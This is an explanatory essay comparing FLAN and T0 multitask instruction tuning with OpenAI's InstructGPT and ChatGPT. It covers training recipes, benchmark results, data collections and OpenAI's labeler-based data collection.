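# Why multitask instruction tuning such as FLAN and T0 did not produce an assistant like ChatGPT

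## What needs explaining about FLAN, T0 and ChatGPT?

FLAN and T0 are language models that were trained in 2021 to follow instructions in ordinary language, FLAN by researchers at Google and T0 by an open collaboration called BigScience. Each group took a large model that had already learned to predict web text and trained it further on dozens of existing research datasets that the researchers had rewritten as instructions with answers. For example, a row from a film review dataset became a question about whether the review is positive, with the correct label as the answer. This further training is called instruction tuning.

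FLAN and T0 succeeded by the standards the two research groups had set. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reported that FLAN did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples first. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of kinds absent from T0's training, even though T0 has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Yet neither model became a general assistant that people ask to draft a letter or fix a program. ChatGPT did, although OpenAI made it in what superficially looks like the same way, by tuning a pretrained model to follow instructions.

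FLAN appeared in September 2021 and T0 in October. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, the default model on its API, which lets outside developers send text to its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI posted the paper on its own site on the day of the API change and on a public preprint server in March. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, made with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

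FLAN and InstructGPT were developed in parallel, although these dates suggest that FLAN led to InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company had deployed an early InstructGPT in January 2021, eight months before the FLAN paper. The same post mentions FLAN and T0 only as related research.

Nobody at Google or BigScience was trying to build a chatbot. Wei and colleagues wanted better scores on types of task that a model had not met in training, and Sanh and colleagues wanted to know whether explicit training on many tasks could produce that ability directly. These aims do not explain why no assistant emerged, because a model can learn to do things its researchers were not aiming for. Wei and colleagues expected that a model tuned in this way would learn to follow instructions "even for unseen tasks",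 and writing a letter is an unseen task. If the training had generalized that far, it should have produced some kind of assistant as a by-product.

### How a base model responds to a question

A base model is a language model before any tuning, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text collection. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The result is text of the kind that tends to follow the original. The most likely continuation of a question is sometimes its answer, but the web also has many worksheets and quizzes, where a question is most likely to be followed by another question. For example, a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

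Ouyang and colleagues give a real example. The prompt defined "serendipity" and then asked, "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 produced three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request, as though it were extending a vocabulary exercise. InstructGPT restated the definition and then followed the request, writing a sentence about a woman named Lori who moves to a new city and stumbles on a job she loves. Its answer was wordy compared with the single sentence that a human writer had supplied as an example.

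Such pairs somewhat overstate InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3. The researchers chose this prompt and four others from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks, though they did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 also received the bare request, without the extra prompt text its users had learned to add. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but that fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt. On another prompt they showcased, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code with a list of multiple-choice options, but the researchers noted that it does answer the question about half the time.

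So the base model often has the ability but doesn't display it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same diagnosis in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When told to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may start listing other topics, such as gravity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the pattern of "text on a random webpage". OpenAI said its tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach anything new. If that is right, tuning mostly determines which of many possible continuations a prompt brings out, so the choice of tuning examples matters a good deal.

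### Supervised fine-tuning and learning from feedback

The simplest way to change the kind of continuation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write out its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j:\, t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

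Here $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the prompt followed by those of the answer, $Y$ is the set of answer tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t_j$ given the tokens before it. The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the loss is $-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8) \approx 1.02$, and it would be zero only if the model gave every answer token a probability of 1. Training adjusts the parameters to make these tokens more likely after this prompt, which may also make suitable tokens more likely after similar prompts.

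If the sum covers every token, this is the ordinary pretraining loss. T0's training fits the formula exactly, because T0 was trained to generate only the answer, not the input. FLAN's training is also supervised fine-tuning, as is the first stage of training for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The formula is the same whether $Y$ is the word "positive" or four paragraphs of advice, and no matter who wrote it. The different results of FLAN and the first stage of InstructGPT must therefore come from the model or the examples, not from the basic learning rule.

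The loss rewards only the one answer supplied with each training example. This is harmless when the task is to classify a film review that has a correct label. But a request for a short story about a frog has many good answers, and the loss penalizes every departure from the reference story, even if the departure is an improvement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments of answers instead. After supervised fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these rankings to score answers by how much people would prefer them. The first model then generates answers to many more prompts, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. A reinforcement learning algorithm (OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring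 answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, and the model is also trained on feedback about its own bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not provide. However, the score only approximates human judgment and can reproduce people's biases. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

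### What "ChatGPT-like" means

We can test the claim that FLAN and T0 did not produce a ChatGPT-like assistant only if we define "ChatGPT-like assistant". Here it means a model that gives ordinary users useful answers to open-ended requests, at a suitable length, over several turns.

An open-ended request is one with many acceptable answers. Wang and colleagues found requests for programming help, résumé tips, pronunciation advice and fan fiction in a collection of conversations that users had shared online. They warn that benchmark scores may not reflect how well a model handles such requests. A suitable length can be anything from a word to a page, depending on what the user needs, and OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT met this condition imperfectly. The first sample in OpenAI's announcement shows a conversation over several turns, in which a user pastes in faulty code, ChatGPT asks what the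 code should do, and the user replies with a fragment that makes sense only in the context of the earlier messages.

The definition leaves out refusing harmful requests, though OpenAI advertised that as well. A model can be a capable assistant without refusing them. For example, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when training InstructGPT, and the model would explain how to shoplift.

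InstructGPT is an in-between case under this definition. OpenAI published a pair of answers to show how it differs from ChatGPT. Asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506. InstructGPT still matters because its paper contains controlled comparisons, whereas the ChatGPT announcement has only a few paragraphs on method.

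The question about FLAN and T0 is what the models could do for a person who typed a request, which is separate from why ChatGPT became popular. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) put ChatGPT at over a million users less than a week after launch, but ChatGPT was also free and open to anyone with a browser. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and John Schulman, also of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability. A team at the AI company Anthropic had also trained a general assistant with RLHF seven months before ChatGPT, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. An explanation of ChatGPT's fame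 would have to account for price and timing.

### Five candidate explanations

Ouyang and colleagues observe that a tuned model's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the training method. The data can be divided further into what the prompts ask for, what the answers look like and how the text marks who is speaking. ChatGPT differs from FLAN and T0 in all five factors, so each is a possible explanation.

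| Candidate | FLAN and T0 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Tasks from research datasets | Requests from OpenAI's customers and from hired writers | Vary the mix of requests; take all answers from one source |
| Answers | The datasets' own labels and reference texts | Answers that people wrote for each request | Keep the requests; replace the answers |
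| Chat format | One instruction, one answer | Single prompts for InstructGPT; dialogue for ChatGPT | Same content with and without marked turns |
| Base model | LaMDA-PT (137 billion parameters); T5 (11 billion) | GPT-3 (up to 175 billion); a GPT-3.5 model | Same tuning data on different base models |
| Reinforcement learning | None | PPO with a reward model | Same model before and after this step |

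Each explanation has some initial support. Research datasets favour tasks that a computer can grade, while users mostly want other things. A model trained on many one-word answers may well give one when someone asks for advice. Training on dialogue gives a model practice in using earlier parts of a conversation, and one of ChatGPT's makers told MIT Technology Review that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". At least in T0's case, the base model was plainly not equal to ChatGPT's. OpenAI itself emphasised reinforcement learning.

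The useful experiments hold four of these fixed, change the fifth, and measure a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. The prompts have to resemble what users really ask, or the test simply repeats the benchmarks on which FLAN and T0 already did well. Wang and colleagues came close to this design when they put twelve instruction datasets into a single chat format and trained a separate copy of one base model on each. But the datasets differed in both their requests and their answers, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. They are also hard to separate in principle, because a question like "Is this review positive?" does not call for three paragraphs, and adding longer answers to the training data soon requires different questions.

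If adding one ingredient to FLAN's recipe produced an assistant, that would show the ingredient was enough, given the rest of the recipe. Removing an ingredient from ChatGPT's recipe and still getting an assistant would show only that it was not needed, and it might still have improved the model a great deal. Much of the disagreement over reinforcement learning seems to involve this difference between what is needed and what helps. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed RLHF, under the slogan "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and considers the evidence against the slogan obvious. But Lambert is mostly concerned with what it takes to build the strongest models, and a much weaker model can still be an assistant in the sense defined here.

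## How were FLAN and T0 built, and what did they achieve?

Google and BigScience rewrote existing datasets as instructions. Some of the datasets date from the early 2000s, and most test a single language skill. A row usually holds one or two pieces of text and a label. The researchers used a template, a sentence pattern with slots, to turn each row into an instruction and a target answer.

### From a dataset row to a training example

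Entailment, also called natural language inference, is one of the standard tasks. Given one text (the premise), the model must decide whether a second text (the hypothesis) follows from it. Wei and colleagues print this example from a dataset called Adversarial NLI:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | A paragraph about the German singer Joey Heindle, who won one television show and came fifth in another although its jury criticised him every week |
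| Hypothesis | "Joey Heindle was highly disliked by people on television." |
| Label | Entailment |
| Template | {premise} Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? {options} |
| Options | Yes; It's impossible to say; No |
| Target answer | Yes |

The prompt contains the paragraph, the question with the hypothesis filled in, and the list of options. The target is the single word "Yes", so the loss covers only that word. Training makes "Yes" more likely after this prompt and every other opening less likely, including one that would begin an explanation.

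BigScience's contributors wrote their own templates for the same task. One reads, "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and maps the three labels to "yes", "maybe" and "no".

Once someone has written ten templates for a dataset, a program can convert tens of thousands of rows into training examples without anyone writing new answers. However, the answers can only be something the dataset already contains. Both groups got more variety out of the same rows by reversing some tasks. For example, a reversed template for film reviews supplies the sentiment and asks for a review, so the review becomes the target. Translation and summarization datasets also have targets longer than a word, so FLAN and T0 were not trained on labels alone.

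### The two recipes

Wei and colleagues gathered 62 public datasets and grouped them into 12 clusters by task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, including up to three that reversed the task. Their base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters and was trained on web pages, Wikipedia and dialogue. Google also fine-tuned LaMDA-PT for dialogue to make LaMDA, so the same base model could be used to build a conversational model.

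Datasets differ greatly in size, and without limits a few large ones would dominate training. The researchers therefore took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset. They then sampled datasets in proportion to their size, counting at most 3,000 examples from each. An entailment dataset with 200 examples had 1/15 of the weight of the largest datasets, instead of 1/150.

FLAN's inputs could be up to 1,024 tokens long and its targets up to 256 tokens, which is very roughly 200 English words. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in total. LaMDA-PT's pretraining data contained 2.49 trillion tokens, about ten thousand times as many.

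For classification tasks, the researchers ended the prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, as in the Heindle example. Without the list, a model can favour an affirmative answer but spread its probability over many ways of wording it, so "yes" itself gets a low score. The list shows the model which wording to use. It also makes the training prompts less like ordinary requests, since people who ask for advice rarely attach a list of acceptable replies.

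BigScience spread the work of writing templates over many more people. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes how the project built a web tool and put out an open call to researchers. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries responded. By the time of the paper, their Public Pool of Prompts (P3) held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, each prompt consisting of an input template and a target template. The organisers asked for variety. In one template for detecting paraphrases, for example, the speaker runs the question-and-answer site Quora and wants to know whether to merge two posts.

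T0 was trained on only 39 of the datasets in this pool, with about eight prompts for each. Two variants, T0+ and T0++, used 49 and 55 datasets. The researchers left out programming languages and anything not in English. Their base model was the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. T5 had learned by filling gaps in web text, so BigScience started from a version that had been trained on a further 100 billion tokens to predict the next token. T0's target outputs had the same 256-token limit as FLAN's.

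### Testing on unseen kinds of task

To test FLAN on unseen kinds of task, Wei and colleagues removed a whole cluster of similar datasets from training, because a model trained on one set of film reviews has already learned the task in another. To test entailment, they tuned a model without any entailment datasets, and also without paraphrase detection because it is so similar. To test translation, they tuned another model on data that included entailment but not translation. FLAN is therefore a family of models, each trained without different kinds of task. BigScience instead trained one main model and kept four kinds of task out of its training: entailment, sentence completion, deciding what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

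All four of T0's held-out tasks come with a fixed set of possible answers, which allowed BigScience to use a method called rank classification. The evaluators don't ask the model to write anything. They compute the probability it assigns to each listed option and count the most probable one as its answer:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in O} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $O$ is the set of options, and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of option $o$. Suppose that after an entailment question a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.02 and "maybe" 0.01. Rank classification records "yes", although the model put 94% of its probability on other continuations and might well produce another quiz question if it wrote freely. A model can therefore get a perfect score by rank classification even if it would not answer the questions when writing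 freely.

FLAN's tests included some writing tasks. Wei and colleagues scored translations by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and used a similar measure for sentences generated from structured data. They did not test summarization because most source documents were too long for FLAN's input.

### Results on the benchmarks

FLAN beat GPT-3 without worked examples on 20 of 25 datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, FLAN averaged 77.4% across templates, against 57.6% for GPT-3. On the hardest part of Adversarial NLI, it scored 47.0%, against 34.5% for GPT-3, which was barely better than guessing among three options. The count of 20 depends on using the template that did best on a separate development set for each dataset. With templates chosen the same way, FLAN also beat GPT-3 on 10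 datasets when GPT-3 was given worked examples.

Instruction tuning changed how the model responds to requests. When the researchers asked the untuned LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most generation tasks with such prompts, so they used GPT-3's specially designed prompts to give it a fair baseline.

BigScience compared T0 with GPT-3 more strictly, reporting the median score across all prompts rather than picking the best one. T0 still matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. It also handled unfamiliar wording better. GPT-3 performed close to chance on nine of the ten P3 prompts tested for one entailment dataset. The training improved tolerance of different phrasings, which an assistant needs.

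Instruction tuning did little for FLAN and T0 on tasks that already consisted of continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks, which included choosing the right ending for a paragraph. T0's score on one of the seven, HellaSwag, rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt.

### What made FLAN work

Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to measure its effect. They held out three clusters and tuned on between one and seven of the others. Average scores on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost 10% on average. Extra templates for the same datasets made hardly any difference.

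Removing the instructions from the training data made the model perform much worse. The researchers tuned one model on only inputs and outputs, so "The dog runs." was paired with its French translation with no mention of translating. Tested with normal instructions on four held-out clusters, this model averaged 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Replacing the instructions with a tag naming the task and dataset gave about 47. Practice at many tasks therefore does not explain the whole gain, and the model must have learned something about how a written instruction relates to the answer. This is the paper's best evidence that FLAN learned to follow instructions of a certain kind.

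In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models of 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks. But BigScience found gains with T0 at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion, so tuning doesn't always make small models worse. The BigScience researchers suggest that T5's different pretraining and their more varied prompts may explain the difference. In their experiments, unlike Google's, using more prompts per dataset did improve the results. Neither group tested these explanations separately.

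### What the two projects measured

The FLAN and T0 experiments both measured transfer from some benchmark tasks to others. The researchers took their task categories from the research literature, and every test needed a stored correct answer or a reference text. For FLAN, an "unseen" task could be entailment for a model trained on reading comprehension and translation. That is a real change of task, but the model still had to answer a short question with a known answer, often chosen from a list. Neither group scored its model on anything like a request for a cover letter or for help with a quarrel, which would be a different kind of change.

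The headline results are therefore compatible with almost any level of ability as an assistant. FLAN's benchmark scores don't show, for example, whether it could write a good letter. Measuring that ability required a trial on real users' requests, which OpenAI later ran after training GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data.

As informal evidence, the FLAN paper's appendix shows FLAN making recommendations, helping with writing and telling a story about a carrot. To get the story, the researchers sampled sixteen outputs with a minimum length of 150 and kept the most probable. The minimum length suggests that FLAN tended to stop sooner. The researchers also report that FLAN failed at two simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. The Danish error may have come from training on many translation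 exercises, although a single example can't establish the cause.

### From dozens of tasks to thousands

FLAN's scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of task clusters to add, so an obvious next step was to collect more tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tabulates how such collections grew, though the figures are only roughly comparable because each project counted tasks differently.

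| Collection | Released | Tasks | Examples | Largest model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | September 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | FLAN, 137 billion parameters |
| P3 | October 2021 | 62 | 12 million | T0, 11 billion |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | April 2022 | 1,613 | 5 million | Tk-Instruct, 13 billion |
| Flan Collection | October 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | Flan-PaLM, 540 billion |
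| xP3 | November 2022 | 71 | 81 million | BLOOMZ, 176 billion |
| OPT-IML Bench | December 2022 | about 2,200 | 18 million | OPT-IML, 175 billion |

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) increased the number of tasks more than twentyfold, but testing stayed much the same. According to *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023), which used the English part of the collection, researchers train on 757 tasks and test on 119 others. They score answers by ROUGE-L, which rewards a model for using the same words in the same order as a reference answer. The 2023 paper limited the model's outputs to 128 tokens, half of FLAN's limit.

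BLOOMZ extended the approach to many languages. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) describes its training data, xP3, which combines multilingual datasets with English prompts. T0 was sixteen times smaller than GPT-3, but the largest BLOOMZ model has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. It came out in the same month as ChatGPT, so by the end of 2022 a lack of parameters could no longer explain why these models had not led to an assistant like ChatGPT.

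The Flan Collection merged FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions and added some dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on it and measured the effect of each design choice. Removing the tasks with inputs and outputs swapped lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 50.3 to 41.7. Adding training prompts with worked examples improved results even on prompts without them.

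The researchers left out one source at a time, ranked the sources by how much the MMLU score dropped, and used the results to guide how much of each to include. Leaving out the tasks taken from T0 lowered the score by 2.6 points. Leaving out dialogue lowered it by only 0.2, and dialogue and programming ranked last. Conversation and code are among the things people most often want from an assistant, but training on them hardly raises a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. A mixture guided by MMLU was therefore bound to favour more exam-like tasks.

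### Flan-T5 as a competitor to ChatGPT

On 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the paper's lead author, Shayne Longpre, announced the collection on Twitter as ShayneRedford (2023). Longpre asked what was the "best completely public competitor" to ChatGPT and answered that Flan-T5 beat every public model the team had tested. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 outperformed OPT-IML (175 billion parameters), GLM-130B (130 billion), and 3-billion-parameter models tuned on the older collections. Longpre also called it promising that the team got these results without human feedback data.

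The evidence behind the announcement consists of benchmark scores. The team tested the models on eight question-answering and entailment datasets of kinds present in the training data, five reasoning datasets, MMLU, and a set of 23 difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. Flan-T5 scored 50.3 on MMLU without worked examples, against 49.1 for the largest OPT-IML, an impressive result for a model 58 times smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard without worked examples, however, the same T5 model tuned on the 2021 FLAN data did slightly better. The comparison did not include ChatGPT, and none of the tests involved an open-ended request or a conversation. The scores therefore show that Flan-T5 was the strongest of these public models on academic tasks, but not whether anyone would have preferred its answers to ChatGPT's.

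The paper's claims are more cautious than the thread's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on human feedback gives strong results on open-ended tasks, though it somewhat lowers performance on traditional benchmarks. They cite experiments with Flan-PaLM as a sign that academic data alone can also make people like a model's open-ended answers more. How far one can get without paying people to write or rate answers "remains an open question", they say. They recommend Flan-T5 as the starting point for training on a specific task because it learned new tasks faster than plain T5 and scored higher.

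### Where the data are used now

Academic collections are still used, usually as one of many data sources. One well-documented example is the supervised fine-tuning data that the Allen Institute for AI released with *Tulu 3* (2024). *Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks down its 939,344 examples by category, with an updated version of FLAN under "knowledge recall" and real users' chats and human-written answers under a general heading. FLAN is included to train factual recall, while other sources supply the conversations.

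Smaller projects have reused all or part of this mixture. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which presents a set of models for Egyptian Arabic, combines the mixture with an earlier version of it. The training data also include Open-Orca, which consists of FLAN examples with explanations added to the answers. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained for about $5,000. Seven sources, including FLAN, make up 45% of the tokens in one of its fine-tuning sets.

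Developers now also use FLAN data earlier in training, during midtraining. In this last stage of pretraining, the model learns from a smaller, carefully selected body of text before it is tuned to be an assistant. FLAN made up about 17% of the 50- and 100-billion-token midtraining mixtures for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and 11% of the 300-billion-token mixture, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Its successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), used 5 billion tokens of FLAN out of 100 billion. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) started from the same 100-billion-token mixture.

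These examples show that the practice continues, but not how common it is. All of them come from projects that publish their data, and several copied the Allen Institute's choices.

The Olmo 3 team kept FLAN because it raised scores on question answering. To test a candidate source, they compared a model trained on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In a larger trial, a mixture with instruction data and written-out reasoning averaged 50.7 on their benchmarks, against 48.8 for one without them, but FLAN was only part of the added data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because its best midtraining mixture added mathematics at the same time. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that even 1% of instruction data during midtraining can reduce the amount of instruction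 tuning a model needs later.

A model can also benefit from instruction data throughout pretraining. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a type of model for analysing text rather than writing it. FLAN makes up 2.2% of its two trillion training tokens. The model could handle multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning, which its developers attribute to the instruction data. They suspect that the mixture of training data affects how well a model appears to do on such tests more than it affects the model's underlying knowledge of language.

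Because FLAN was built from benchmarks, training on it can mean training on benchmark questions used for evaluation. When the Olmo 3 team searched their midtraining data for such questions, FLAN was one of the main sources, and its templates sometimes contained a complete validation or test set. For the reading benchmark DROP alone, the team removed more than 60,000 training examples from FLAN and similar sources. After the cleaning, scores fell substantially on DROP and some other benchmarks but barely changed on others.

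## How did OpenAI collect its training data, and how did it use them?

Google and BigScience started from datasets that already had answers, while OpenAI started from its API, through which customers sent text to GPT-3. At first OpenAI had hardly any instructions to train on, because customers knew that GPT-3 continues text and gave it text to continue. For example, someone who wanted names for a baby boy might type a heading and a numbered list, with "Alfred" and "Theo" on the first two lines and the third left blank.

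*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports on a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author. According to the report, the team was already researching human feedback before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. Shortly before the API launch, a colleague suggested building a more user-friendly way to interact with the models. Ouyang said that making the original models reliable enough for commercial use took a surprising amount of work, and that even this sometimes failed.

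### From hired writers to customers

To get its first instructions, OpenAI paid contractors to invent them. Ouyang and colleagues call these contractors labelers and describe three kinds of prompt that they wrote:

- Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the whole set stayed varied.
- Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their labels.
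- User-based prompts followed the uses that customers had described when applying for access to the API. To protect the applicants' anonymity, a separate labeler first turned their descriptions into vague, general tasks.

The researchers could turn a single few-shot prompt into many training examples. If a labeler wrote an instruction with five tweets and five labels, they could make five examples, each asking for one tweet's label and showing the other four tweets as context. This is close to what Google did with its templates, except that a labeler wrote the tweets and labels as well as the instruction.

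OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' answers to these prompts and released the result as a beta in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing text to a model and reading its reply. Because the model accepted instructions, customers sent it instructions, which OpenAI used to train later versions. OpenAI notified customers of this whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model. It did not use text from customers' own finished applications, because informed consent was harder to get there.

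To collect these requests, OpenAI first needed a passable instruction-following model, so it trained one on prompts its labelers had invented. Recording what people sent to plain GPT-3 would not have produced the same requests, because what people type depends on what they expect the model to do.

The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also split the data by customer, so the test requests came from customers whose prompts were not in the training set. The prompts went into three datasets:

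| Dataset | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons, for the reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine model answers |
| Prompts for PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Only 1,430 of the human-written demonstrations used to train InstructGPT answered requests from OpenAI's customers. Labelers wrote the prompts for the other 89%, many of them by the few-shot method. OpenAI used customers' requests mostly in the later stages, where they made up 80% of the comparison prompts and all of the PPO prompts.

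These customers were also unrepresentative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the employees' contacts. The PPO prompts came from roughly 5,200 customers, who contributed six each on average.

### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the customers' prompts in the comparison dataset into ten use cases. The examples below are based on ones the researchers made up to resemble real prompts.

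| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Write the assistant's next line to a customer who wants to cancel a subscription |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
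| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 and explain the rating |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story included in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

The model has to answer "open" questions from what it learned in training, while "closed" questions come with the text that contains the answer. A "chat" prompt was a transcript that the customer had typed, often with a description of the assistant's character, and the model had to write the next line. OpenAI had therefore trained InstructGPT on some conversations before collecting the dialogues it added for ChatGPT.

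The PPO prompts had a similar mix, but the demonstrations, most of which came from labelers, had a larger share of closed tasks. The answer had to come from material in the prompt in 27% of the demonstrations and 19% of the comparison prompts.

About 26% of the comparison prompts contained an explicit constraint, such as a limit on length, and labelers marked about 8% as ambiguous. At least 96% of the data was in English, and code was rare, but InstructGPT could still follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang told Andresen's interviewer that he suspected this ability came from the variety of customers' uses.

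### The people who wrote and ranked the answers

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and carried out the main evaluations. OpenAI hired them through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could talk to the contractors regularly, and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

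Candidate labelers took a four-part screening test. The researchers compared each candidate's judgments with their own, first on which texts were sensitive and then on how to rank several model answers. They also graded the candidate's written answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on both kinds of judgment and six out of seven for writing. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

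Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high for such a varied task, and it matches the agreement between researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. But to save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so where labelers would have disagreed, the reward model learned from one person's taste.

The written guidelines for labelers describe an assistant. A helpful answer should follow the user's intention and help with the task. It should use clear language, answer the question the person meant even if they phrased it badly, and avoid rambling or repeating the question. If a request is too confusing, the model should ask for clarification. It should not invent circumstances, for example by saying in a polite email reply that the user is busy this week but free the next. In borderline cases, labelers were to imagine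 which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and it revised their instructions as the project went on. The published guidelines come from the final evaluations, in which labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks.

### Step 1: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

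OpenAI first trained supervised models on the labelers' demonstrations, using the same loss as FLAN and T0. The training ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the dataset. After the first epoch, the models became worse at predicting demonstrations they had not trained on, which is normally a sign to stop. However, people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer, and the reward model also scored those answers higher.

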